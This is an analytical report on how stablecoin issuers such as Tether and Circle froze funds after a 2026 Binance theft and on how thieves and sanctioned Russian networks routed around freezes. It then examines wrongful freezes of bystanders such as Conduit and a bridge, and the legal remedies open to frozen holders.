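None of the $119 million went back to Binance. The threat of a freeze reduced the attackers' profit, but the money they lost went to unrelated people running fast software.

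### What share of the money was stopped

Several companies counted what was stolen and what was frozen or seized:

- TRM counted $2.7 billion out of $6.36 billion at 00:30 UTC on October 30, or about 42%.
- Chainalysis put the theft at about $6.4 billion, and its estimate of $2.8 billion frozen makes about 44%.
- Elliptic, another analytics company, put the share at about 44% of $6.43 billion, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).
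- Binance reported about $2.85 billion out of $6.34 billion on November 3, or 45%.
- Arkham counted $2.8 billion out of $6.01 billion, or 47%.

The totals differ partly because each company counted at a different time. The companies may also have valued the stolen coins at different prices or included different addresses. Some accounts also say Circle froze more than TRM reported. Weeks and Kharif report $1.1 billion of frozen USDC, while TRM's count from the first night was about $825 million, so Circle may have frozen more later.

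These percentages reflect what the attackers stole more than how well the issuers did, because no issuer could have frozen the stolen bitcoin. A fairer measure is the share of the stolen freezable tokens that the issuers froze, which can be estimated from TRM's figures. The tokens that escaped, according to Novaknown, were the 325 million USDT sold for ether, 300 million USDT that went into JustLend (a lending protocol on Tron), 60 million USDT that went into Aave (a larger lending protocol), and the 48 million RLUSD.

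| Token | Frozen (millions) | Escaped (millions) | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDT | 1,770 | 685 | 72% |
| USDC | 825 | None listed | Nearly all |
| RLUSD | 40.5 | 48 | 46% |
| USD1 | 27.8 | None listed | Nearly all |
| Total | 2,663 | 733 | 78% |

So the issuers froze about 78% of the freezable tokens. This estimate is probably a little high, because the list of escapes may be incomplete. A rough lower estimate is about 68%, which assumes that all $911 million in Arkham's count of swaps started as freezable tokens and adds the 360 million USDT in the two lending protocols. The true share is probably between two-thirds and four-fifths.

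Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, points out that the attackers didn't own all of the addresses the issuers froze. The frozen total may therefore include other people's money, which could also make the estimate inaccurate.

Circle's near-perfect result is surprising because its freeze came three minutes after Tether's. The attackers seem to have rushed to get rid of USDT and left the USDC for later, perhaps because they expected Circle to wait for a court order, as its public position suggested. If so, Circle's reputation for slowness helped it here, but it can't help again now that Circle has acted quickly.

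Freezing the tokens also doesn't return them. In *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack*, Chowdhary (2026) reports that the freezes cut the estimated loss to between $3 billion and $4 billion, but that estimate assumes Binance eventually gets the frozen money back. Binance's claim to the USDC will probably take longer to settle than its claim to the USDT, because so far only Tether can burn frozen tokens and reissue them.

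### Bybit and the mix of assets

In February 2025 attackers stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. Weeks later, about $43 million, or roughly 3%, had been frozen. The 42% frozen after the Binance theft looks like a large improvement in the industry's response.

Most of the difference comes from which assets the attackers took. The money stolen from Bybit was in Ethereum tokens, according to TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack*, and Novaknown describes it as almost all ether. Even if Tether and Circle had responded within a minute, they would have had almost nothing to freeze.

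The share of a theft that issuers can stop is the share of the stolen funds held in freezable tokens multiplied by the share of those tokens that issuers freeze in time. At Binance, about $3.4 billion of the $6.36 billion stolen, or 53%, was in freezable tokens. Issuers froze 78% of those tokens in time, or about 42% of the total stolen. At Bybit, almost none of the stolen funds were in freezable tokens, so the share frozen in time hardly mattered.

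Binance lost so many stablecoins because the attackers emptied its hot wallets, which exchanges stock with the assets customers usually withdraw. A thief who could choose what to steal would take ether and bitcoin first.

Novaknown concludes that the mix of assets explains the contrast and the response made no difference. That is right about Bybit, where the issuers never had much chance to respond. It would be wrong as a general rule, because an issuer's willingness to act matters a great deal once there is something to freeze. In the Drift theft, the attackers converted the stolen funds into USDC, and Circle did not freeze it.

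### What Arbitrum and Aave did

Two of that night's interventions had nothing to do with an issuer, although news reports often include them in the same total.

Arbitrum is a network that runs on top of Ethereum and handles transactions more cheaply. Its Security Council is a committee with emergency powers over the network. At 00:08 UTC, four hours after the theft began, the council used those powers to take 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB (Arbitrum's own token), together worth about $30 million, from an attacker's address without having the private key.

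The sum was only about 1% of everything frozen or seized, but the council took control of ether, which Tether and Circle can't do, and moved it away instead of locking it in place. Nobody can freeze ether on Ethereum itself, but on a network where a committee can override the ledger, the committee can freeze or move any asset, including ether.

The attackers deposited 60 million USDT on Aave as collateral and borrowed about 19,760 ether, worth roughly $46 million at the time. If they never repay the loan, they have in effect sold the USDT at a discount of about 23%, nearly twice the discount they accepted on the open market. Aave then froze the affected markets, which prevents new loans, but the borrowed ether was already gone. The USDT stayed in a shared pool, where a targeted freeze could not reach it.

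Coinbase, another exchange, blocked transactions involving the compromised Binance addresses. This closed off one place to sell the stolen tokens but did not stop them from moving on a blockchain.

### A new address every 25 seconds

After the first night, the attackers still had more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, together worth about $2.4 billion. They also had other coins they had barely touched, including 233.46 million XRP worth about $296 million. Ripple could freeze its dollar token but had no way to freeze XRP, the native coin of the XRP Ledger.

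The attackers then spread the money across many addresses, using a new one every 25 seconds on average, by Elliptic's count. Lacsina, in *Binance hackers used over 10,000 wallets to move stolen billions*, reports on an investigation that found more than 10,000 addresses in all. Opening 10,000 at that pace would take just under three days. The attackers could open as many addresses in about 29 hours as Tether froze in all of 2025, which was 4,163 by BlockSec's count.

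Most of these addresses probably held ether or bitcoin, so Tether and Circle couldn't have used a list of them. But a stablecoin thief can open new addresses just as easily. If the attackers had scattered the USDT at this pace from the start, identifying addresses would have become the slowest of the four stages and would never have finished.

The attackers then left much of the ether alone for about two weeks. On November 17, according to Basis Desk's *Binance Hack Wallets Move $137M in ETH to Thorchain* (2026), they moved 74,880 ether, worth $136.8 million, to new addresses and started swapping funds into bitcoin through THORChain, a trading network that had resumed after halting on October 31. The ether they moved was about 18% of what they had held at the end of October.

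Those figures imply a price of about $1,827 per ether, more than a fifth below the price on the night of the theft. By holding 420,000 ether as the price fell, the attackers took a paper loss of about $210 million, well above the $119 million they lost through bad trades. The ether they had bought for $325 million was worth about $223 million by then. Swapping a stablecoin for a native coin avoids an issuer freeze but adds the risk that the coin's price will fall. Even so, the attackers did better with the ether they bought than with the USDT that Tether froze.

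The courts became involved much later. By November 24, Binance had obtained a worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi and served the order along with a list of about 26,000 addresses, according to the Korean journalist 채 (2026) in *바이낸스, 동결명령 전에 63억 4,000만 달러 먼저 투입…엔지니어 노트북이 뚫렸다*. The order covers up to $6.5 billion, but that is not the amount recovered. Because it comes from a foreign court, it would not count as a lawful order under the GENIUS Act.

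The order may still help recover money that reaches a company. Redbord told EconoTimes that further recovery depends on investigators finding the funds at exchanges in time for authorities to secure them. An exchange that receives stolen ether can refuse to pay it out, and the list of 26,000 addresses would make it hard for the exchange to claim it had no warning.

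## Where value goes when an issuer cannot reach it

When the Binance attackers sold USDT, they mostly bought ether. A holder who fears a freeze could also switch to another company's dollar token, a stablecoin run by a protocol, a token issued in a country that ignores US orders, or a coin designed to hide its users. The choice affects who could still stop a payment, how much the value of the holder's money will fluctuate, and how much the holder can convert before the price worsens.

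### Who could still stop each asset

Switching from USDT to another US issuer's token costs very little, because both trade near a dollar, but it only changes which company has to freeze the funds. The Treasury's proposed rules would require every permitted issuer to be able to block unlawful transactions. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) reports that OFAC also wants extra civil penalties for knowing violations. Switching can still delay a freeze, because somebody has to alert the second company. Ripple, for example, froze the Binance attackers' RLUSD an hour after Tether's first freeze.

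Apart from USDC, these tokens are small. On November 12, dollar stablecoins other than USDT and USDC totaled about $43.5 billion. If Ahmed and Bhattacharya's proportions still held, about $13 billion of that was in rivals with conventional reserves and about $31 billion in tokens with other designs.

A7A5 is a stablecoin pegged to the Russian rouble. Its issuer, Old Vector, is in Kyrgyzstan, where a US court can't make it freeze anyone's tokens. The token's supply was worth about $540 million in January 2026, according to a summary of Elliptic's research by the news aggregator Particle.news. Holders who owe dollars bear the risk that the rouble will fall against the dollar, and trading depends on two markets, one against roubles and one against USDT.

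DAI and USDS are dollar stablecoins that a protocol creates against collateral. Stablecoin Insider places them between company tokens and tokens that nobody can freeze, because no company holds a blacklist but the protocol's voters can change its settings. A vote could add a freeze function to USDS, whose contract is replaceable, but not to DAI, whose contract is fixed. Tokens with no administrator stay small and thinly traded. Stablecoin Insider attributes this to the lack of a central company, which can freeze a token but also brings it bank accounts, regulatory approval and buyers.

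Stopping a payment in ether or bitcoin would require nearly all block producers to refuse it, except on networks such as Arbitrum, where a committee can override the ledger. These are by far the largest markets. Basis Desk's *THORChain Resumes Swaps Amid North Korea Scrutiny* (2026) puts bitcoin at 59.6% of a $2.61 trillion crypto market on November 3, which is about $1.56 trillion. The roughly 120 million ether in existence, at $2,285 each, were worth about $275 billion. But holders are exposed to volatile prices, as the Binance attackers were in November.

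Among privacy coins, Monero hides the sender, recipient and amount of every payment, and Zcash lets users hide them. *Criming On The Blockchain* (2024) points out that both are much harder to use and much less liquid than bitcoin. Exchanges can trace bitcoin and refuse only the stolen coins, but they can't do that with Monero, so the cautious choice is to refuse it altogether, as Binance did in 2024.

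| Asset | Who could stop a payment | Approximate size | Price in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another US issuer's token | The issuer, which must obey US orders | $70 billion for USDC, $13 billion for smaller rivals | Steady |
| A7A5 | At most its issuer, by choice | $0.5 billion | Follows the rouble |
| DAI and USDS | Nobody for DAI; a vote could add a freeze to USDS | Some part of $31 billion | Usually steady |
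| Bitcoin and ether | Nearly all block producers together | $1.56 trillion and $275 billion | Volatile |
| Monero and Zcash | Nearly all block producers, who may not see whose payment it is | Far smaller than bitcoin | Volatile |

### DAI's dependence on USDC

DAI comes from the lending protocol MakerDAO, which was renamed Sky in 2024. A borrower might lock up $150 of ether and receive 100 new DAI. If the ether loses too much value, the protocol sells it to cover the loan. No issuer can freeze DAI made this way.

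Loans alone didn't hold DAI's price steady, because people sometimes wanted more DAI than borrowers were willing to create. So the protocol also began to exchange DAI for USDC at one to one. This helps steady the price because traders can profit from any gap between the two coins, and their trades close it. But the protocol then holds USDC at its own address, where Circle can freeze it.

Suppose 100 DAI exist, 60 borrowed against ether and 40 issued for USDC deposits. If Circle froze the protocol's USDC, all 100 DAI could still move, because DAI's code doesn't check Circle's blacklist. But holders could no longer swap their DAI for USDC, and only $60 of the backing would still be accessible, since the extra ether behind the loans belongs to the borrowers. DAI would probably trade between 60 cents and a dollar, depending on whether people expected Circle to lift the freeze. If USDC backs a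 share u of all DAI, a freeze could push the value of each DAI down to about 1 − u dollars. That share keeps changing, because anyone can deposit or withdraw USDC.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it held part of Circle's reserves. USDC's price briefly fell by more than a tenth, and DAI, which was partly backed by USDC, fell with it. A freeze of the USDC backing DAI could also affect DAI's price.

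So Circle can damage DAI as a whole but can't stop one person from spending it. It would also have good reason not to try, because freezing the protocol's reserves to reach one DAI user would repeat the Zama case on a much larger scale. The protocol could replace its USDC, but the obvious stable alternative is US government debt, and the companies that would hold it have to obey courts too.

### Flight within minutes

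A thief who wants to sell quickly has to consider how much the market can absorb. In the simplest kind of trading pool, a seller who adds S dollars of a stablecoin to a pool already holding R dollars of it loses a fraction S ÷ (R + S) of the sale's value, ignoring fees. If the pool holds $100 million of the stablecoin, the seller loses about 1% on a $1 million sale, 9% on a $10 million sale, and half on a $100 million sale.

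Arbitrage traders soon refill the pool with ether from elsewhere, so someone who can wait between trades loses much less. The Binance attackers lost 12% on $325 million, as they would have in a single pool with about $2.3 billion on the dollar side.

The thieves moved far more slowly once they were less exposed to freezes. By the morning of November 7, Elliptic had traced about $175 million of the stolen assets into roughly 2,300 bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). That is about $20 million a day, compared with $16 million a minute in the first swap. Most of their remaining funds were in native coins, so they had little reason to pay for speed.

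The funds that were still moving changed addresses quickly. 品傳媒's *以太坊區塊重組意外卡住THORChain 幣安駭款洗錢路徑暫時受阻* (2026) reports Elliptic's finding that the attackers' main distribution address on Tron sent money out in every one of 31 consecutive hours, with no gap longer than 46 minutes. About 150 receiving addresses usually passed the money on within two minutes. Elliptic concluded that software was almost certainly making the transfers, whereas the Bybit launderers had worked roughly office hours. Money that moves every two minutes goes through eleven addresses in the 23 minutes that Tether needed to act on an outsider's alert.

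Freezing part of a stolen sum can also prompt the thieves to move the rest. In April 2026, attackers stole about $292 million from KelpDAO, a DeFi protocol, and left 30,766 ether, worth about $75 million, on Arbitrum. TRM Labs calls this almost inexplicable, given how much control Arbitrum's Security Council has. The council froze that ether, about a quarter of the stolen money, and the attackers then rushed to swap about $175 million of their remaining ether for bitcoin. Anyone who can freeze only part of a sum does better to find all the reachable parts first and freeze them together.

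### Garantex and the rouble token

Substitution over months differs because people have time to build a new system. The best-documented case is Garantex, a Russian crypto exchange that the US sanctioned in 2022. It then handled more than $60 billion between April 2022 and March 2025, according to the Davis Center's *Blockchain Statecraft*.

In March 2025 Tether froze $27 million of USDT linked to Garantex, and US law enforcement acted against the exchange at the same time. Garantex closed, although the frozen sum was only about half of its average daily business. An exchange needs tokens on hand to pay withdrawals, and customers won't deposit more if they think the issuer will freeze the next balance too.

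Garantex customers' balances were entries in the company's own records, which its operators could honor elsewhere. According to Cointelegraph's *Russian ruble stablecoin A7A5 tied to Garantex successor* (2025), Elliptic's founder, Tom Robinson, told the Financial Times that users could have outstanding balances credited to new accounts at an exchange named Grinex. Grinex denied any link to Garantex. By June 2025, it had handled at least $9.3 billion of the ruble stablecoin A7A5.

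A7A5 launched by February 2025, a month before Tether's Garantex freeze, so the freeze did not create it. The payments company behind the token, A7, dates to 2024, when the Russian state bank PSB set it up to help Russian businesses pay partners abroad. The freeze probably gave people a reason to use A7A5. *Elliptic*, a Particle.news summary of research on leaked A7 files, describes A7 rearranging its wallets after the freeze and promoting the token.

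Estimates of how much A7A5 moved vary a great deal:

- Chainalysis' *Crypto Sanctions* (2026) counted $93.3 billion in less than a year. It put Grinex's total for 2025 at no less than $4.76 billion, about half of what the Financial Times had reported by June. Counting deposits and withdrawals separately would double a figure, which may explain some of the gap.
- PSB's chairman claimed nearly $140 billion from the launch to August 2026.
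- FinCEN counted at least $179.1 billion from February 2025 to June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Officials Join Supervisory Council of A7 Payment Network* (2026).

None of these is a good measure of trade. FinCEN's total works out to about $350 million a day for a token with a supply worth about $540 million, so the average token would have changed hands every day and a half. Businesses paying for imports don't usually move money that quickly. *Ruble-Backed A7A5 Stablecoin Moves $9.3B on Sanctioned Russian Exchange Successor Grinex* reports that Elliptic's analysts saw "rigid fixed patterns" in many of the transfers, which suggested that the operators were moving their own funds around.

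Sanctions followed in stages. PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*, from a Polish foreign policy institute, gives most of the sequence:

- In August 2025 the US sanctioned A7, Old Vector and Grinex.
- In October 2025 the EU banned all transactions related to A7A5.
- In April 2026 the EU banned dealings with Russian and Belarusian crypto service providers in general.
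- In May 2026 the UK, which had already sanctioned Grinex and Old Vector, extended its sanctions to the A7 network and several exchanges, including HTX.

On October 1, 2026, OFAC sanctioned the whole A7 network as a transnational criminal organization.

These measures seem to have hurt the token. By January 2026, daily turnover had dropped from more than $1.5 billion to about $500 million, and the issuer had not created a large batch of tokens since July 2025. In July 2026, *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, reported a fall of 96%. If that is measured from the peak, daily turnover was down to about $60 million.

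PSB's $140 billion figure is compatible with Elliptic's view that sanctions had nearly stopped trading in the token. PSB gave a running total since the launch, which never goes down, even if trading has almost stopped. Staunstrup (2026) compares the two in *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna* and wrongly writes that they can't both be right.

A7A5 also never replaced USDT. The leaked files include a request for 2 million USDT from A7's treasury, and wallets linked to A7 and its allies processed more than $8 billion in stablecoins over 18 months. The podcast *A7A5*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the token as a bridge from roubles into USDT. Foreign suppliers want dollars, so Russian buyers still need USDT to pay them.

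Buying USDT just before a payment reduces the amount Tether can freeze. Suppose a firm pays suppliers $10 million a day. If it keeps a week's worth of payments in USDT, Tether can freeze $70 million. If it keeps its money in A7A5, which Tether cannot freeze, and buys USDT an hour before each payment, Tether can freeze only about $400,000 on average.

### Whether freezes drive other holders out of USDT

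Garantex's customers were under unusual pressure, and ordinary holders do not seem to be following them into tokens that nobody can freeze. Such a shift should reduce Tether and Circle's market share, but their combined share was about as large in November 2026, after the largest freezes on record, as it had been in June.

The drop in total supply in November is weak evidence that holders feared freezes, because crypto prices fell in the same weeks and traders probably needed fewer stablecoins.

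Some earlier shifts were toward tokens that issuers can freeze. Demand for USDT rose after Circle's Tornado Cash freeze, and Hamas moved from bitcoin to USDT. Both shifts suggest that holders care much more about how likely an issuer is to act against them than about whether its code allows it.

Market shares are too coarse to show this kind of movement. A7A5's entire supply equals about 0.2% of all dollar stablecoins, so these totals would barely change even if everyone who used it moved all their holdings. A better test would compare how holdings changed after each large freeze among holders who resemble the owners of frozen addresses with how other holders' holdings changed over the same period.

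### The refund error that slowed the launderers

Every conversion needs a counterparty with the asset the seller wants, often an exchange or a bridge. RUSI's *Enhancing the EU Response to Crypto-Enabled Sanctions Circumvention* argues that governments should target these conversion points more than the tokens, because anyone can create a token but few can make it exchangeable for dollars.

THORChain converts coins between blockchains with no company in charge. Independent node operators jointly control vaults of coins on several blockchains. For example, a user sends ether to one vault, and the operators sign a payment of bitcoin from another. THORChain processed most of the money from both the Bybit and KelpDAO thefts. TRM Labs reports that THORChain's developers and operators claim it can't reject transactions or be shut down centrally.

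On October 31, two days after the Binance theft, it stopped. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* and 品傳媒 describe how:

1. A user sent 10 ether to a THORChain vault, and THORChain credited the deposit.
2. Ethereum then replaced the block that contained the deposit with another one. Such a reorganization happens when two versions of the latest block compete and the network keeps only one.
3. The deposit no longer existed, but THORChain refunded it anyway, and did so twice.
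4. An automatic check found that the vault held less ether than it should and halted ether swaps.
5. Within about two minutes, node operators stopped signing payments on ten blockchains.

The operators stopped everyone from trading to protect their own money after an error worth about $46,000 at that week's prices, and trading volume fell to zero. They did not have to identify a thief to do this. Chainalysis noted that the halt delayed the laundering of a large amount of the stolen money, but gave no figure.

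Other services stayed open, which limits how much the halt can have achieved. In the first two days, a researcher known as SomaXBT traced about $242 million leaving through Tron, and only $44 million of it, or 18%, had gone through THORChain. The halt did have one advantage over a blacklist, because switching to a new address doesn't get around a service that has stopped for everyone. Elliptic found that when a bridge refused a deposit, the attackers' software automatically sent the money again from a new address.

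Swaps resumed on November 3. According to Basis Desk, operators restored bitcoin shortly after noon Eastern time and ether about three hours later, while three of the blockchains stayed closed. The FBI had asked operators to block the attackers' addresses. Before the restart, the founder of the research firm Pangolin Intelligence warned that operators who voted for it would knowingly be helping North Korea. He estimated that laundering made up more than 99% of THORChain's volume on days tied to major North Korean thefts, but he published no supporting data. THORChain co-founder Chad Barraford responded to the pressure by saying that operators have only public information. Another co-founder, JP Thor, pointed out that nobody knows who all the operators are.

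Public information was enough in this case because the FBI had published the addresses. The halt also undercuts the claim that THORChain can't stop. It is still unclear whether the operators could agree to turn away particular customers, and they have shown little interest in doing so. An issuer can put pressure on such a service by freezing the stablecoins it holds, as Tether has done with THORChain vaults.

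### Most sellers still want dollars

Swapping into a native coin arguably only postpones the problem. Few suppliers, landlords or employees want to be paid in ether, so whoever holds it will eventually want dollars, and the easiest ways to get them are through a freezable token or an exchange that checks identities.

EconoTimes' *Chainalysis Tracks Binance Theft Funds Through Tron DeFi* (2026) reports that within two days the Binance attackers were swapping TRX, a native coin that no issuer could freeze, back into freezable stablecoins. They then deposited the stablecoins in DeFi protocols, where a targeted freeze is harder.

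Value that comes back within an issuer's reach can still escape a freeze. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that the Cambodian financial group Huione was still sending about $1 million of USDT a day to accounts at Binance in July 2025, two months after US authorities had named it a primary money laundering concern. In all, ICIJ counted more than $408 million in such transfers. The money got through even though USDT can be frozen and Binance identifies its customers.

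Thieves can also wait before cashing out. TRM Labs expects the people who robbed Drift in April to take months or years to sell their ether. According to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), about $2.35 billion from the Binance theft was still in wallets linked to the attack on November 22, and $149 million in bitcoin had gone into coinjoins, transactions that combine many people's payments to hide who paid whom.

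The argument also fits theft better than it fits payments. A thief has to convert stolen funds at some point to enjoy them, but a seller that accepts ether can spend it with other sellers that accept ether and put off conversion indefinitely. An issuer cannot intervene until one of them needs dollars.

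## Wrongful freezes and harm to bystanders

A thief who expects a freeze can swap into ether within minutes. A business that keeps its working cash in USDT or USDC has no reason to hurry, so when an issuer makes a mistake, the money is usually still there to freeze. The mistake can take three forms:

- The issuer freezes an address that has nothing to do with the suspected wrongdoing.
- It freezes the right address, but other people's money is in there too.
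- It has good grounds for a freeze but keeps it in place for too long.

Better tracing would prevent many freezes of the wrong address, but it wouldn't end a long freeze. It also wouldn't help the other users of a shared pool, because an issuer can only freeze the whole pool.

### The wrong address: Conduit's working cash

Conduit, a cross-border payments company, kept about 2.76 million USDT in a wallet that it compares to an operating bank account. Tether froze the wallet on September 24, 2025. Baird (2026) reports in *Conduit sues Tether over $2.76 million freeze* that Conduit sued Tether in Manhattan federal court on October 5, 2026, after more than a year without access to the money.

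InternetUA's *Conduit подала до суду на Tether через заморожені $2,76 млн у USDT* (2026) sets out how Conduit thinks this happened:

1. Brazil's federal police were investigating a company called BULL and a related firm, Onix, which had been a Conduit customer.
2. The police gave a list of suspicious addresses to the T3 Financial Crime Unit, which Tether runs with TRM Labs and the Tron network.
3. Tether then picked out more addresses by itself, and Conduit believes its wallet was one of them.

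Conduit says Onix last used its platform on April 22, 2025, four weeks before the wallet existed, and that none of Onix's money went through the wallet. It also says that the police confirmed they had never flagged the wallet, and that a Brazilian court confirmed Conduit was not under investigation.

Only the freeze is beyond dispute, because it is recorded on the ledger. The rest is one side's account, and no court has ruled on it. According to Conduit, Tether has never explained the freeze and did not answer a formal demand that Conduit's lawyers sent on August 19, 2026. The claim about Onix should be fairly easy to test for anyone who knows which addresses Onix used, since the wallet's transactions are public.

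Tether might also have had a reason unconnected with Onix. The wallet had handled more than 4,400 transactions worth over $1.1 billion in four months, and some of that money could have had criminal origins that Conduit couldn't see. BlockSec's *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk and Treasury Security Management Whitepaper* warns companies that stolen tokens can pass through several addresses before an ordinary customer uses them to pay a bill. If the company puts that payment in its main wallet, the whole balance can be frozen. BlockSec sells screening for this risk, but the danger to the whole balance follows from the code, which doesn't let Tether freeze only part of it.

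The turnover also shows why the harm can exceed the frozen sum. The wallet handled about $8.7 million a day, so the frozen 2.76 million USDT was roughly eight hours' business. Conduit says the freeze forced it to process fewer customer payments, lay off staff and close offices.

### Other people's money: sixteen wallets and a bridge

On March 23, 2026, Circle froze 16 Ethereum addresses at once without warning their owners. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026) reports that Circle was following an order in a sealed civil case in New York. The known owners included online casinos such as Rain.gg and 500 Casino, the currency broker Herofx, and the payment processors Finrax and Coinsbuy. Seven addresses had no publicly known owner at first.

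Using public documentation, AMLBot identified one of the seven as the Ethereum end of a bridge that the DFINITY Foundation runs to its own blockchain, the Internet Computer. After the freeze, the contract could not send USDC, so every withdrawal of USDC to Ethereum failed. Some users had already started withdrawals, and their money was stuck partway.

AMLBot suspects that the plaintiffs' investigators used software that groups addresses by the payments between them. A bridge deals with so many businesses that such software can easily misclassify it as part of a suspect's network. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess. The case is sealed and the order is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the plaintiffs, the court or Circle made the mistake, or whether any disputed money had passed through the bridge. If none had, it was the wrong address to freeze. Either way, the bridge's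 other users were bystanders, like the depositors in Zama's pool two months later. On October 9, 2026, Tether also froze and then released THORChain vaults, which pool many users' coins.

Circle's written policy reserves the right to object to an order that covers a platform's commingled funds if Circle reasonably determines that the freeze would threaten its stablecoin, USDC. This protects USDC more than it protects depositors. Freezing a large exchange's address would probably meet that condition, but freezing a small bridge's address might not, no matter how much its users lost.

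The first wallet Circle released belonged to the gaming site Goated.com and held 130,966 USDC, according to The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash*. The article cites the blockchain investigator ZachXBT, who had publicly attacked the freeze. By March 28 Circle had released five of the 16 wallets, according to *‘Crypto’s Sherlock’ Says Circle Is Undoing USDC Wallet Freeze* (Basu, 2026). The bridge was still on the blacklist on March 26, and Circle had not said when it would release the others.

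### A freeze 112 days ahead of the warrant

Two Thai businessmen are suing Tether in Manhattan over about 42.4 million frozen USDT. The Defiant checked the dates on the ledger for its article *Tether Froze $42.4 Million Three Months Before A Seizure Warrant, Lawsuit Says*. Tether froze ten Ethereum addresses over two and a half minutes on October 30, 2025. The seizure warrant cited in the complaint is dated February 19, 2026, 112 days later.

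The warrant supports Tether to some extent, because a judge signs one only after finding probable cause to seize the money. Probable cause is well short of proof of a crime, and the businessmen may yet show that the money was clean. Even if the suspicion was sound from the start, for almost four months they had no known court decision to challenge.

Freezing first and getting a warrant later is an established practice. In a forfeiture complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice describes an address that Tether froze around June 21, 2024. A judge issued a warrant 61 days later, on August 21. Tether then destroyed the tokens and, around November 20, issued 577,578 USDT to a wallet controlled by US law enforcement. In another case, the department obtained a warrant in January 2024 but couldn't serve it on Tether within the allotted 14 days, because Tether was in the British Virgin Islands and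 had to coordinate the destruction and reissue with the police.

A long freeze can also be the right outcome. Thieves took about $210 million from the Multichain bridge in July 2023, and Circle froze three addresses holding $63 million of the stolen USDC. TodayOnChain's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* reports that US prosecutors later planned to lift the warrant behind the freeze because nobody had identified the thieves. Releasing the addresses would have returned the money to them. Multichain's liquidators asked a New York bankruptcy court to intervene, and in October 2025 it ordered Circle to keep the addresses frozen until further notice, according to The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025). By then the freeze had lasted far longer than 112 days, but a judge had heard the reasons for continuing it.

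### What a frozen holder can do

Holders usually discover a freeze when a transaction fails, since the token contracts have no way to notify them. They then have to find out who wanted the freeze. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide from a law firm that takes such cases, recommends roughly this order:

1. Save the transaction history, the customer records and all correspondence.
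2. Find out whether Tether acted alone, for the police or because of sanctions.
3. Send Tether proof of who owns the money, where it came from and what it was for.
4. If the police asked for the freeze, make the same case to them.
5. If Tether seems likely to destroy the tokens, ask a court for an injunction.

People whose funds are frozen may get no answer from the police they are referred to. Riverstone Consultancy, a Texas company, had 44.7 million USDT in eight wallets when Tether froze them in April 2025. According to DL News' *Tether froze $44m in crypto for the Bulgarian police*, Riverstone says that Tether referred it to a Bulgarian police department and that the department ignored its inquiries. Riverstone argues that the police should have used the channels in Bulgaria's treaties with other countries.

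However, Riverstone may not be an innocent victim. It holds the money for a client it won't name, and ZachXBT traced the tokens back a few transfers to several investment frauds. Riverstone's lawyer didn't answer questions about where the money came from. A lawsuit alone doesn't show that a freeze was wrongful, because guilty holders also object to freezes.

Circle's procedure is clearer, but holders can do little at Circle itself. Its policy allows a release once the court or authority formally confirms that the order no longer applies, so holders have to persuade that court or authority. This is at least possible when the case is public. In *Hurlock v. Kelsier Ventures*, for example, investors in a token called LIBRA asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York to freeze about $110 million of the proceeds, and their motion named the defendants and the assets. But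 the businesses whose funds Circle froze in March 2026 couldn't read the order against them.

Circle is an American company, so an American court can clearly hear a case against it. Tether has more room to argue that it is out of reach. Conduit, Riverstone and the Thai businessmen all sued it in the Southern District of New York, and two earlier decisions give them some hope:

- In August 2019 a New York state court rejected Tether's argument that it had no jurisdiction over an investigation by the state's attorney general, according to Goodwin's *In the Matter of the Inquiry by Letitia James* (2019).
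- In 2025 a federal bankruptcy judge let part of a lawsuit by the failed crypto lender Celsius go ahead against four Tether companies, in U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's *Celsius Network Limited v. Tether Limited*.

Neither case was about a freeze, and a court could still decide that freezing a Thai businessman's tokens from abroad has too little to do with New York.

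The known waiting times range from days to more than a year.

| Holder | Issuer | Start of freeze | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goated.com | Circle | March 23, 2026 | Release within three days |
| Four more wallets in the same batch | Circle | March 23, 2026 | Release within five days |
| Zama's pool | Circle | May 2026 | Court lifted the freeze after three days |
| Riverstone | Tether | April 4, 2025 | No release by the time it sued, six months later |
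| Thai businessmen | Tether | October 30, 2025 | No release by the time they sued, about ten months later |
| Conduit | Tether | September 24, 2025 | No release by the time it sued, 376 days later |

These cases may make Tether look slower than it is on average, because a holder who gets a quick release has little reason to sue. Circle's quick releases followed a public outcry or a court decision, and most holders with frozen funds can't count on either.

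The wait is more dangerous because Tether can destroy the frozen tokens. EMM Legal warns that the holder can then only claim compensation, which is harder to win. Tether could still issue replacements, but in the American cases it sent them to the government, so the holder would have to recover the money from the government.

### What a release rate of 3.6 percent can show

The usual figure for how often Tether reverses a freeze comes from BlockSec. According to Unlock Blockchain, Tether released 3.6%, or about 150, of the 4,163 addresses it froze on Ethereum and Tron in 2025. EMM Legal writes that only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses have "ever" come off the list, but BlockSec counted only 2025. In the earlier data in *Decoding TRON*, releases on Tron come to a little over 6% of freezes.

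Tether's low release rate of 3.6% could mean that it rarely makes mistakes or that it rarely corrects them. Suppose every release corrects an error. If Tether corrects all its errors, 3.6% of its freezes were wrong. If it corrects half, 7.2% were wrong, and if it corrects one in ten, 36% were. The true share of wrongful freezes could also be below 3.6%, because Tether may release an address for other reasons, for example when the police drop a case or the holder makes a deal with them.

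Many wrongful freezes would never lead to a release. Someone with $300 at a frozen address won't hire a lawyer, and someone who has lost interest in an address may never notice. The count also doesn't adjust for how recent a freeze is, and an address that Tether froze in December 2025 had little time to come off the list. The Conduit and Thai freezes both date from late 2025 and were still in place when the holders sued.

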